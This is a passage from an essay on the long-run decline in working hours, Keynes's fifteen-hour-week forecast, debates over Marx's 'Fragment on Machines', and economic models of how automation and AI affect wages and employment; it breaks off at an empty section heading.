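For more recent years, *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from the Japanese labour research institute JILPT, reproduces figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The institute warns that the figures are suitable for following one country over time but not for comparing levels between countries.

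| Annual hours per worker | 1985 | 2000 | 2024 | Change, 1985–2000 | Change, 2000–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,821 | 1,617 | −13% | −11% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,465 | 1,331 | −12% | −9% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,542 | 1,491 | −7% | −3% |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,526 | 1,512 | −5% | −1% |
| United States | 1,882 | 1,880 | 1,796 | 0% | −4% |

### Hours per person

When more people take jobs, a shorter working week adds less to a society's free time than it seems to. *A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis, 2009) estimates how Americans divided their time between 1900 and 2005. Weekly hours per worker fell from 53 to under 38, but weekly hours per person of working age fell by only five or six, because a larger share of working-age people had jobs.

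Among people aged 25 to 54, paid hours per person did not fall, because women's hours rose as much as men's fell. Women did less housework and men did more, and the average for everyone aged 14 and above fell by half an hour a week. Teenagers and people in their early twenties worked fewer paid hours, but they spent nearly all of the freed time in school.

Ramey and Francis defined leisure as time left after paid work, housework, schooling and personal care such as sleep. By that definition, the average American gained four or five hours a week over a century. People over 65 gained fourteen hours, while those aged 25 to 54 gained five by 1980 and lost them by 2005. Marx had noticed that a family could lose free time without anyone's working day getting longer if the wife and children also took jobs. Twentieth-century America only partly fit that pattern, because wives took paid jobs while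 children stopped working.

In *How Much Does the World Work?*, Gethin and Saez (2026) found similar patterns in surveys from 160 countries. Young and old people work much less in rich countries than in poor ones. But once Gethin and Saez account for school attendance and pension coverage, national income no longer predicts how much either group works. A country with no pension system can therefore get richer without its old people retiring.

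Weekly figures understate how much retirement matters over a lifetime. Crafts (2021) calculated in *The 15-Hour Week* that a 20-year-old British man could expect under 5 years of retirement in 1931 and over 16 in 2011. His expected lifetime hours of leisure and housework rose by 58 per cent, from about 169,000 to 268,000. Living longer added about 72,000 waking hours, while doing less paid work freed about 27,000, or about a quarter of the gain.

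### Laws, wages and the eight-hour day

These records start too late to measure the effect of the Ten Hours Act of 1847. Britain had the shortest working year of the fourteen countries in 1870, which fits its early start on factory law. But the Act covered only women and young people in textile mills, and after the compromise of 1850 they could still work 60 hours a week. The average full-time British worker worked 57 hours a week in 1870. Something else must have kept hours down in other trades, and Huberman and Minns note that unions often led the campaigns for a shorter day.

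Those campaigns increasingly demanded an eight-hour day. Australia was the first country to pass eight-hour laws on a broad scale, and its average week fell from 56 hours in 1870 to 45 in 1913. American unions struck for the eight-hour day on 1 May 1886, and European workers later adopted May Day. In 1919 the new International Labour Organization's first convention called for an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week in industry.

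Working hours fell abruptly around that date. In 1913 the average week ranged from 45 hours in Australia to more than 62 in Italy. By 1929 it was between 45 and 49 hours in all fourteen countries. The convention cannot be the whole reason, because Britain and the United States did not ratify it and their weeks still fell to 47 and 48 hours. Unions had grown in Europe, and many more men could vote. Belgium passed a series of laws shortening the working week after all men gained the vote in 1893.

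The statistical evidence that voting shortened working hours is weaker than the Belgian example. Huberman and Minns estimated that the Dutch working week would have been about two hours shorter if turnout in 1880 had been 65 per cent, as in France, instead of 20. The estimate is imprecise, and in Italy turnout rose sharply before 1913 while hours hardly changed.

Many economists give a simpler explanation: people with higher wages can afford more time off. But a higher wage also means giving up more pay for each hour off, so it could lead people to work more or less. Huberman and Minns found that between 1870 and 1900 a 10 per cent higher wage went with a working week about 1 per cent shorter. At that rate, wages would have had to rise about fivefold between 1913 and 1929 to explain the drop in the average week from 57 hours to 48. But their estimate compares jobs within the same country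 and year, so it may miss the effect of everyone getting richer together.

Some employers lost little by shortening the day. Robert Gardner's weavers at Preston, for example, produced as much in eleven hours as in twelve. Such results made a shorter day easier to win, but employers may still have had little to gain by offering one. Employers could also withdraw concessions. In the 1920s some American firms introduced paid holidays to win workers away from unions, but a survey of 300 establishments after the Depression began found that more than half had suspended or ended them.

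Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, cover the longest period, estimating hours for the whole world from 1800 to 2025. They find that when output per hour rises by 1 per cent, hours fall by about 0.15 per cent. They call this relationship "political" because most of the decline came between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were growing. Productivity was also rising for most of that time, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. The best evidence that politics mattered is that hours fell in bursts while productivity rose more steadily.

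### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In 1930, soon after the largest of these falls, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a century later. He assumed there would be no important wars and no important growth in population.

Keynes divided human needs into those we feel regardless of what other people have and those we feel because we want to be superior to them. He thought that the second kind might have no limit, but that people would soon satisfy the first and then prefer to spend their energy on something other than making money. He expected that, out of habit, people would still want some work to keep them contented, so they would share what was left in three-hour shifts, working fifteen hours a week.

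In 1930, Keynes called unemployment caused by machines "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and did not explain who would make employers share the work. Two years later, Russell imagined a pin factory whose owners would dismiss half their workers instead of sharing the work among them.

The income forecast has held up well despite the Second World War. British output per person in 2011 was just over five times its 1931 level, by Crafts's figures, and Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found that the United States was on course for an eightfold rise by 2029. But British men still worked 1,840 hours a year in 2011, whereas a fifteen-hour week would have meant 780. The American working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970 and then levelled off, standing at 38.5 hours in 2012.

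Friedman blames inequality for most of the forecast's error. The median American family's income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by 0.3 per cent a year after that. Average output kept rising, but most families did not get the higher income that was supposed to let them work less. The timing fits his explanation, since family incomes and the working week both levelled off in the early 1970s.

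But stalled incomes can explain only part of the gap. In Andreescu and colleagues' long-run relationship, hours fall by about 30 per cent when output per person rises eightfold. That would have cut the American week from 47 hours to about 33, less than halfway to fifteen. So even if every family had shared fully in growth, Keynes would probably still have been wrong by a wide margin.

New wants account for some of the rest. Real consumption per person in Britain was 4.7 times as high in 2011 as in 1931, so people took most of the gain as goods and services. Keynes allowed for needs that depend on comparison with others but did not expect them to matter so much. But new products appeared throughout the century, so they do not explain why the American working week shrank for forty years and then stayed the same.

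Work also became less unpleasant. Professionals and managers made up less than 5 per cent of American workers in 1870 and are now more than a third, while farm work has almost disappeared. Friedman points out that this change, too, was well under way before the 1970s. It may still help explain who works long hours. In 1974 highly educated British men did 36 minutes less paid work a day than men with little education, but by 2014 they did 13 minutes more. They may like their jobs better, or long hours may bring them larger promotions and pay rises.

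Crafts adds that people who expect sixteen years of retirement have to save for it. They worked longer in middle age to do so, and part of the free time that Keynes expected them to have every week came in retirement instead.

### Why Americans kept working

New products, office jobs and wider inequality reached Europe as well as America, so none of them easily explains why German hours kept falling after 1973 while American hours almost stopped falling. The economist Edward Prescott blamed European taxes, which leave workers with less of what they earn from an extra hour. *Global Working Hours* (Gethin and Saez, 2025), a large international comparison, found that people aged 20 to 59 work less where taxes on labour are higher, but the link disappeared after accounting for laws on working hours and the share of workers in formal jobs.

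Huberman and Minns attribute 45 per cent of the gap in annual working hours between Germany and the United States in 2000 to Germans' extra days off. Counting public holidays, Germans had 29 days of holiday a year in 1950 and Americans had 18. By 2000 Germans had 42.5 and Americans had 20. European governments made paid holidays compulsory, whereas the United States has no legal minimum.

Americans already had fewer days off than Germans in 1900 (5 a year compared with 18), long before modern taxes or welfare states. Huberman and Minns suggest that short journeys to work in thinly populated countries made it easier to go in for an extra day, and that workers who moved around a lot preferred higher wages to shorter hours. If so, European laws may partly reflect what Europeans already wanted. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses New Zealand's history to argue that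 Huberman and Minns underrate what governments can do.

The evidence on unions is unclear. Huberman and Minns write that unions shortened the working week after 1970, but their coefficient for union membership is positive, which would mean slightly longer weeks. Unions may have reduced working hours more through holiday laws than by shortening the week.

Unemployment insurance also influenced whether recessions led to shorter hours or dismissals. Many European workers shared the available work during recessions, and early insurance schemes in continental Europe paid benefits to people on short time. Schemes in the United States, Canada and Australia did not. An American worker put on half-time lost half their wage and received no benefit, while one who lost the job could claim. This gave workers and employers a reason to prefer dismissals to shorter hours.

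Even so, Americans did share work for a while in the 1930s. The federal government encouraged it, and the average week fell from 48 hours in 1929 to 37 in 1938. French law cut the week from 48 hours to 39 over the same years. By 1950 the week had lengthened again, to 42 hours in the United States and 45 in France.

### How much of the saved time workers received

According to Andreescu and colleagues, workers worldwide averaged about 3,200 hours a year in 1800 and average about 2,100 now, while output per hour has risen 24-fold. A worker could now produce a year's output from 1800 in about 133 hours. Higher productivity could therefore have cut the working year by 3,067 hours, but it fell by 1,100, or 36 per cent of that amount. Workers spend the remaining hours producing more than people had in 1800, including more machines, schools and hospitals.

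Marx's claim that machinery lengthens the working day fits the early nineteenth century better than any later period. Andreescu and colleagues report that hours rose in Europe in the first stages of industrialisation, when workers had little organisation. Marx also claimed in the Fragment that workers must take over the surplus before free time can grow for everyone. That was too strong, because hours fell by more than a third in Western Europe and North America while private employers still owned most firms. By 1866 he supported a legal eight-hour day as a necessary first step, which is closer to what happened.

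Real hourly pay for non-supervisory American workers outside farming and government also rose, from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, both in 2013 dollars. Output per person kept growing over the next forty years, but by 2013 these workers' pay had slipped to $20.13 an hour, and the American working week was about as long as in 1973.

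## How later readers used the Fragment, 1939–2026

The first edition of the *Grundrisse* came out in Moscow between 1939 and 1941, more than seventy years after *Capital*, and few people read it during the war or after an East German reprint in 1953. More people read it from the late 1960s, when many on the left wanted an alternative to the official Marxism of the communist parties. Heinrich (2013) writes in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’* that the notebooks "seemed to offer something for everybody". They had more philosophy than *Capital* and more about workers' agency. A complete English translation followed in 1973.

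By then Italian readers already treated the pages on machinery as a separate work. The journal *Quaderni Rossi* had printed them in 1964 as "Frammento sulle macchine". *Marx against Marx* (Spence 2019) credits this title to the translator, Renato Solmi, while *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (Pasquinelli 2019) credits Raniero Panzieri, who published the translation. The English *Collected Works* uses the title "Fixed Capital and the Development of the Productive Forces of Society", which describes the contents better.

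Also in 1964, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse drew on these notebooks in *One-Dimensional Man* when he discussed how automation might free people. Marcuse remarked that the passage he quoted did not mention class struggle or impoverishment. Angry Bear's *Marx's "most realistic… most amazing insight!"* (2022) responds by quoting 320 words on class and pauperism from the same manuscript, and notes that six more pages on those topics follow. In those pages, which readers who start at page 690 miss, Marx explained why workers whom no employer needs cannot support themselves by working fewer hours.

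### Knowledge in workers' heads

*Quaderni Rossi* belonged to a movement called workerism (*operaismo*), whose members argued that workers' resistance drives changes in technology. The philosopher Paolo Virno, who came out of this tradition, compared the workerists' use of the Fragment to a western in which the hero quotes the Old Testament whenever he is in trouble. In the 1960s they cited it to deny that science in factories was neutral, and in the 1970s to criticise socialist states for glorifying labour. By the 1980s they were using it to describe an economy moving away from the assembly line.

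Antonio Negri gave the passage its most influential reading in lectures in Paris in 1978, published as *Marx Beyond Marx*. He thought capitalism had turned all of society into a factory. If people also contribute to production outside working hours, employers have no separate quantity of labour to time. Negri concluded that labour time no longer regulated wages and prices, and that employers now set them by power alone.

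Virno and the economist Carlo Vercellone developed this argument in two essays of 2007, which Tony Smith examines in a chapter of *In Marx's Laboratory* (Bellofiore, Starosta and Thomas, 2013). Vercellone traces who knew how to do the work. Until about 1800, craftsmen had this knowledge, and employers struggled to control them. Machinery then moved much of it into equipment that employers owned. In the twentieth century, workers won mass education, and by the late 1960s many refused to be treated as appendages of an assembly line. Vercellone thinks this refusal largely explains why profits fell at that time. Employers responded by reorganising production around workers' knowledge, with short production runs and constant redesign.

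Virno listed the abilities this kind of production uses: language, learning, memory, abstraction and self-reflection. He held that they exist only in people and can't be built into a machine. They also develop largely outside working hours. If a software designer solves a problem on the walk home, using things she learned at school and from friends, her forty contracted hours are a poor measure of the labour the solution took. Vercellone therefore wanted to replace the labour theory of value with a theory of "knowledge-value".

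Neither thought capitalism had collapsed as a result. Virno wrote that the tendency Marx described had been "actually fully realised" under capitalism, without the liberation Marx expected. Firms kept control through insecure jobs, household debt, and patents and copyrights that make knowledge artificially scarce.

This reading moves the general intellect from machinery to people, and it has some support in the text. On pages 711 and 712, Marx wrote that free time makes people more productive, so one can regard it as producing fixed capital, "this fixed capital being man himself". But he was describing what free time could do for people in general, while Virno and Vercellone applied the idea to employees who had not been given free time.

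### Four steps to a breakdown

Heinrich thinks the passage these readers rely on contains a mistake that Marx later corrected. He breaks its argument into four steps. Machines replace direct labour, the work people do in the production process itself. Direct labour therefore stops being the great source of wealth, labour time stops measuring wealth, and production for exchange collapses.

Heinrich's objection depends on a distinction Marx drew clearly only in 1859. Concrete labour is a particular activity, such as weaving, that makes a particular useful thing. Abstract labour is what weaving and tailoring have in common when people exchange cloth for coats, and only the time the work normally takes counts towards it. Hand-loom weavers competing with the power-loom did as much concrete labour in an hour as before, but only half as much abstract labour.

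Heinrich accepts that machines could keep replacing concrete labour with no obvious end. But the wage limit, which Marx had not yet worked out in 1858, restricts which machines capitalist firms will install. Heinrich is right that the limit exists, but it moves as machines become cheaper. A job that is too expensive to automate now may not be in ten years.

He then asks what Marx meant by wealth. If Marx meant useful goods, direct labour was never their one great source, because fertile soil and good tools also help to produce them. If he meant value, the labour that went into building the machines counts too. Suppose a roll of cloth takes six hours of weaving, and the yarn and the wear on the loom represent another four. A better loom cuts the weaving to one hour and the rest to three. Direct labour has fallen from 60 per cent of the total to 25 per cent, but labour time still measures the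 cloth's value, which has fallen from ten hours to four.

If labour time still measures value, the reason Marx gave for the collapse no longer holds. Heinrich adds that it was never clear why difficulty in measuring value should bring down an economy. He thinks Marx overlooked this problem because Marx already expected a collapse. An early plan for Marx's book listed crises together with the dissolution of a society based on exchange value. But the crisis of 1857 soon ended, no revolution followed, and capitalism emerged stronger.

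By 1867 Marx had also found a simpler explanation for what he had called the moving contradiction. The eighteenth-century economist François Quesnay had asked why manufacturers, who care only about what their goods will sell for, keep trying to make them cheaper. Marx answers in *Capital* that manufacturers care about the surplus, which making goods cheaper can increase, as in the ten-hour example. If making goods cheaper raises profits in this way, it is not obviously destroying the system.

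Heinrich's argument shows that labour time can still measure value however much work machines take over, but not that enough labour will remain for capitalism to continue. If machines also built the machines, the labour needed to make the roll of cloth might fall from ten hours to ten minutes, and a similar fall for every other product could leave most people without work. Marx considered that possibility in the manuscript for Volume III, where mass unemployment brings about the revolution.

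### Did labour time ever measure wealth?

Smith makes a related objection to Virno and Vercellone. Capitalists have always used things they did not pay for, which Marx called free gifts. Smith's examples include soil that took millions of years to form, the unpaid care that women give their families, and research in public laboratories. Labour time never measured the wealth that these gifts helped to produce, so the growing importance of knowledge cannot have stopped it from doing so. Software written by volunteers is another free gift to the companies that use it.

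Nguyen, in *Against Autonomy*, similarly accuses these writers of confusing the time it takes to make goods with the time that determines their value. Pitts (2016), in *Beyond the Fragment*, also disputes the "crisis of measurability". He treats value as a social form that rests on conflict between people, which can continue whether employees make cars or write advertisements. So a change in the kind of work people do is not in itself a step towards communism.

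Smith admits in a footnote that Marx's own words support Virno and Vercellone, since the sentence on page 705 says that labour time must cease to be the measure of wealth. Smith thinks Marx lost sight of the difference between value and wealth when he wrote it. Virno and Vercellone can therefore fairly claim to follow the Marx of 1858, though he had changed his mind by the time he wrote *Capital*.

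They also don't need the last of Heinrich's four steps, because the modern capitalism they describe survives after labour time has stopped working as a measure. Trott (2018), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’ as science fiction*, offers another defence. Critics judge the passage as economic science, but Trott suggests reading it politically, as one might read a story about the future. A story can help people see what is wrong with their working lives even if it doesn't predict the future accurately. This reading protects the Fragment from Heinrich's objections, but it also means that nobody can use the Fragment as evidence of what automation will do.

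Smith gives two counterexamples to Virno and Vercellone's claim that employers could no longer control knowledge work by the clock. Call-centre workers in poorer countries read prewritten answers from a screen while software times them. At American Express, staff who handled requests for credit used a program that approved or refused the loan and set the interest rate, which left them little to research or judge. Smith accepts that some people have more freedom, such as the Google engineers who could spend one day a week on their own projects. But he thinks Virno and Vercellone generalised from unusual jobs. They also underrated what earlier factory workers knew. Vercellone himself wrote that assembly lines would have stopped if workers had done only what their instructions said.

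Spence disputes what the Fragment is about. Marx used the phrase "general intellect" once, in a sentence about what the growth of fixed capital indicates. Elsewhere he wrote of the "social brain" and the "general state of science", and each time he was interested in knowledge because machinery absorbs it. According to Spence, every society has its own general intellect, and the new thing in 1858 was a system of machinery that could put so much of it to use.

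Spence regards the Fragment as a failed thought experiment. In his newspaper articles of the time, Marx blamed the crisis on trade and debt, but in the notebook he left out buying and selling and looked for a crisis inside production. Spence adds that Marx never developed the argument afterwards. Spence overstates both points. On page 708, Marx described firms that have to stop work because they cannot sell what they have made. He also returned to disposable time in the manuscripts of 1861 to 1863, and to free time in the passage on the realm of freedom. He did drop the forecast of a breakdown caused by labour time ceasing to measure wealth.

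### Unnecessary work and free goods

The historian Moishe Postone did not expect the moving contradiction to end in a collapse. *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) starts from the distinction between value and material wealth. If one weaver doubles her output, an hour of her work creates more value than an hour of her rivals' work until they catch up. After that, an hour of weaving creates the same value as it did originally, although it produces twice as much cloth. Postone compared this to a treadmill. The quantity of goods keeps growing, but firms still need people's working hours because profit comes from surplus labour.

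Postone argued that more and more work becomes unnecessary for producing what people need, but people still have to do it to earn a living. He cited page 706, where Marx writes that capital "posits the superfluous in growing measure as a condition" for the necessary. On this reading, a machine could make half the working day unnecessary without shortening it, and only a deliberate change in how people earn their living would free the time.

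Postone's account fits the United States after 1973 better than Germany, where hours kept falling even though firms also had to compete and make a profit. The treadmill explains why firms resist shorter hours, but laws and unions have often overcome that resistance without ending wage labour.

More optimistic writers used the Fragment to forecast abundance. In *PostCapitalism* (2015), the journalist Paul Mason argued that information undermines markets because copying it costs almost nothing. Once someone has written a program, competition pushes the price of another copy towards zero, and a firm can charge for it only by preventing others from copying it. Mason therefore expected free and cooperative production to spread. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), Aaron Bastani extended the argument about falling costs from information to energy, food, minerals and labour.

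Mason supported his forecast with a theory that capitalism moves in waves of about fifty years. Lucas notes in *The Free Machine* that smoothing random numbers can also produce waves, although Mason cites researchers who found the waves in unsmoothed figures for economic output.

Cheap digital copies do not make other goods cheap, so a person who can download any book for free still needs a wage to pay rent. Even if food and energy became nearly free to produce, the owners of the land and machines could keep most of the gain. Mason and Bastani both know this and propose political reforms to share the benefits. So do Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, whose *Inventing the Future* (2015) treats full automation as a goal to campaign for. In *The Limits of Post-Operaist Marxism*, Ike calls the Grundrisse, and the Fragment in particular, their "ultimate point of reference".

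The Corner House's *Postcapitalism and Perpetual Motion Machines* compares such hopes to the dream of a machine that runs forever without fuel. The comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who forgets that machines need energy and materials. But the physics that makes perpetual motion impossible doesn't prevent machines from working without people.

### Is a trained AI model fixed capital?

Virno and Vercellone place the general intellect in workers, and Spence places it in machinery. Marx wrote the phrase in English, and it comes from a British argument about both workers and machinery. Pasquinelli traces it to the March of Intellect, the campaign for popular education in the 1820s, though Virno had suspected a source in Aristotle or Rousseau. In 1828 *The London Magazine* credited new and cheaper ways of teaching reading and writing with improving "the general intellect of this country".

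Pasquinelli thinks Marx found the idea of the "general intellect" in an 1824 book by the socialist William Thompson, who complained that society stunted it by keeping knowledge from women. In both texts, the phrase means what is in people's minds. But Thompson also argued that knowledge could become a power hostile to workers once machines had taken it from them.

To explain how machines take it, Pasquinelli uses an idea from Charles Babbage, the mathematician who described the falling price of net-making frames. Babbage observed that a new machine usually copies an existing division of labour, and Marx repeated the point on page 704. Babbage also applied it to mental work. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had divided the calculation of logarithms into simple steps for many people to do by hand. Babbage designed his Difference Engine, a forerunner of the computer, to carry out those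 steps mechanically.

Pasquinelli's *Vectors for Workers* (2025) applies this account to AI. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it can predict text that people have written. They train image systems in a similar way, and online workers paid by the task labelled the pictures in ImageNet, an early collection made for this purpose. Babbage needed someone to break a job into steps before he could build a machine to do it, whereas in machine learning the computer finds the patterns in examples of finished work. Pasquinelli calls this the "automation of automation".

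A trained model fits Marx's definition of fixed capital quite well. It takes a lot of labour and equipment to produce, lasts through many rounds of use, and loses value when a better one appears, as Babbage's frames did. It also matches his description on page 694 of skill and knowledge that capital has absorbed. But a loom has to be built again for each new factory, whereas a developer can copy a model almost for free, though running each copy still takes servers and electricity.

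If this is right, AI is a problem for Virno's theory. In 2007 he could reasonably say that nobody could build language and abstraction into machinery. Models now translate, write programs and hold conversations, so employers can buy at least part of what he thought existed only in workers. Ike's subtitle calls automation the "elephant in the room" for this school. Pasquinelli, whose work grew out of the same tradition, suggests that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 marked the end of the optimistic idea of a knowledge society, because the idea's supporters had underestimated how easily knowledge could be automated.

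Pasquinelli nevertheless argues that AI cannot do without living workers. He cites 2024 research on model collapse, in which models get worse when trained on text that other models produced, and concludes that AI companies will always need fresh material from people. The experiments show a real risk, but they do not show that it is unavoidable. Developers can keep the older human text and filter what they add. They can also run the programs a model writes and train only on the ones that work. Pasquinelli's further claim that language models are already struggling because of model collapse is wrong, since the leading models have continued to improve.

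Larry Lohmann, a researcher at the Corner House, makes a more sweeping claim in a 2026 interview, Bianet's *Larry Lohmann*. He calls AI "dead labour", Marx's term for past work stored in machines, and says that it can never replace living labour because capital needs both. In *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, Lohmann (2026) also rejects the idea that making models larger will produce a general artificial intelligence. These are separate arguments. Even if capitalism as a whole needs workers to create value, as Marx thought, an individual firm could still replace all of its staff. The theory of value does not establish whether a model can do a particular job, which depends on the model.

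Lohmann's evidence about how companies build AI is stronger. He points to badly paid people in Kenya, India and Madagascar who help train and maintain the systems, some of whom suffer serious mental and physical harm. So a trained model can be a store of past knowledge and still depend on people working now, just as Marx's automatic factory needed watchmen.

But leisure depends more on how many people are needed than on whether any are. Suppose a translation agency trains a model on the past work of its hundred translators and keeps ten of them to check the results. The agency still depends on living labour, but ninety people have lost their jobs, and the remaining ten may work as long as before.

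Negri and Michael Hardt argued in 2017 that people should take over such machines instead of rejecting them. Translators who owned the model together could all stay on and share the checking. Translators at an agency that someone else owns have less power to demand this than they had when the knowledge was only in their heads.

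## Economic theories of how far automation can go, 2010–2026

Like theories of value, most job forecasts of the 2010s do not settle whether ninety translators who lose their jobs to a trained model will find other work. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted in 2017 that machines could replace 47 per cent of American jobs within two decades. A year later, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini put 14 per cent of jobs across 32 countries at high risk. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (Deranty and Corbin, 2022) reviews many such forecasts, which rest on assumptions about the skills that jobs require and machines can match. These forecasts do not establish whether the machine will cost less than the worker, or what the worker will do next.

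### When automation reduces the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks. Making a shirt takes spinning, weaving, dyeing, design, accounting and sales, and either people or machines can do each of these. They assume that firms use a machine for every task it can do more cheaply, which is close to Marx's wage limit. Most of their theory is about what happens after firms adopt the machines.

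When a machine takes over a task, workers lose the income from it and the labour share falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. The machine also lowers costs, so firms produce more and need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do, which is the productivity effect. In the reinstatement effect, firms invent new tasks that people do better than machines, such as designing databases, and these raise the labour share again.

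They measure the demand for labour by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers, which equals value added multiplied by the labour share. Suppose an economy has a value added of 100, and automation cuts the labour share from 60 to 50 per cent.

| | Value added | Labour share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Machines slightly cheaper than workers | 105 | 50% | 52.5 |
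| Break-even | 120 | 50% | 60 |
| Machines much cheaper than workers | 130 | 50% | 65 |
| Slightly cheaper machines, plus new tasks | 110 | 58% | 63.8 |

In the second row the economy is richer, but employers spend an eighth less on labour. They might employ fewer people, pay them less, or do some of both; the theory doesn't specify which. Value added has to rise by 20 per cent before spending on labour returns to its original level.

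The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If software costs £9 to do work that used to cost £10 in wages, the firm saves only £1, but the worker is displaced just as if the software had cost 10p. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry more about "so-so technologies" than about brilliant ones. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced many people even though customers generally thought it was poor.

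Savings are also small where wages are low, so automation there is more likely to reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this is why robots seem to have harmed workers less in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing populations made factory workers scarce, than in the United States.

American farming shows how displaced workers can find jobs elsewhere. Horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread quickly between about 1850 and 1870, and labour's share of agricultural income fell from 33 to 17 per cent. But industry was growing and used more labour for each dollar of output. Its labour share rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890 as factories created new kinds of work, and total demand for labour increased.

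Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the same effects for the United States after the Second World War.

| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the first period, new tasks made up for almost all the displacement. In the second they made up for only half, and over thirty years the shortfall reduced the demand for labour by about 10 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement from falls in an industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain, rather than by counting tasks. The labour share could also fall because unions lost power or large firms raised their prices, and this method would count such a fall as automation.

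### Bottlenecks

Automation can raise the pay of people whose work is hard to automate. Suppose a legal case takes eight hours of drafting and two hours in court, and clients pay £1,000 for it. A lawyer working forty hours a week handles four cases and earns £4,000. If AI does the drafting for £50 a case, the same lawyer can handle twenty cases a week. Even if the price falls to £400 a case, the lawyer earns £7,000 a week after paying for the AI, because court work is the bottleneck and every case still needs it.

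If a hundred lawyers handle 400 cases a week and automation lets each handle five times as many, there must be five times as many cases to keep them all employed. If the lower price only doubles the number of cases, forty lawyers can do all the work. Those forty may do very well, but the other sixty have to find another occupation.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies the idea to a whole economy. It assumes that the tasks in production are complements, so that a lot of one does not make up for too little of another. As machines make some goods abundant, those goods get cheaper, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever still needs human labour. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, when he observed that industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of the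 economy.

In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. At 2 per cent a year, people would have only 13 per cent of the original tasks left after a century. Yet labour would end up with about two-thirds of all income, because everything else depends on those few tasks.

Nobody in the model gains leisure, though, because Aghion and colleagues fix the total amount of labour. The same workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. The model also lets every worker move to any remaining task, so a translator can become a surgeon or an electrician without retraining. It explains why wages could stay high under nearly complete automation, but it assumes that displaced workers find other work.

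In Jones and Tonetti's model, from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), firms choose which tasks to automate. A firm switches to a machine when the machine produces more per pound of rental cost than a worker does per pound of wages. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at a given task. At that rate, a machine that costs twice as much as a worker for the same output would take about 23 years to become competitive, if wages and rental costs stayed the same.

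In Jones and Tonetti's preliminary projections, American growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. The projections depend on a list of past automated tasks that the two economists obtained by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains the delay by noting that although a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

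### When AI can do every task

A bottleneck protects workers only while machines cannot do the task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that period to be short for programmers. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of its forecasters moved his middle estimate for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group moved its forecasts only slightly earlier in its second-quarter update. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and a system that can do a job may still cost more than the person who does it now.

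In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the economics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do more demanding tasks each year. They took the dates in two of their four simulations from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

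| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | every task within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | every task within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | many tasks quickly, but never all | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

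Wages collapse before machines can do everything because too many workers end up competing for the tasks that are left. Suppose an economy has ten units of machinery for every unit of labour, and a unit of either does the same amount of work at any task both can do. When machines can do only half the tasks, workers are scarce because only they can do the other half. Once machines can do more than ten-elevenths of the tasks, the rest cannot occupy all the workers, so some have to do the same tasks as machines, for what it would cost to use a machine. In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations, wages drop by about 85 per cent as the share of tasks automated rises from 83 per cent to 91 per cent.

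Building more machines raises this threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. In the burst scenario, investment eventually catches up and labour becomes scarce again, but wages take nine years to recover. In the two AGI scenarios, labour never becomes scarce again.

Korinek and Suh also dispute the idea that new tasks will protect workers from automation. Writing instructions for AI systems was a new occupation, but it consists of tasks people already did: deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. A machine that can do each of these tasks can do the new job as soon as the job exists. If this is right, the reinstatement effect that helped American workers after 1947 will disappear as AI becomes more general.

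With the numbers used in the four simulations, wages that collapse fall to a little over a third of their starting level, which is what people in this model could produce with no machinery at all. Output grows by 18 per cent a year in the two AGI scenarios. The model has a single household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it gets richer even as its wages fall. Real households own very different amounts of capital, and many own hardly any.

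### The price of computing as a ceiling on wages

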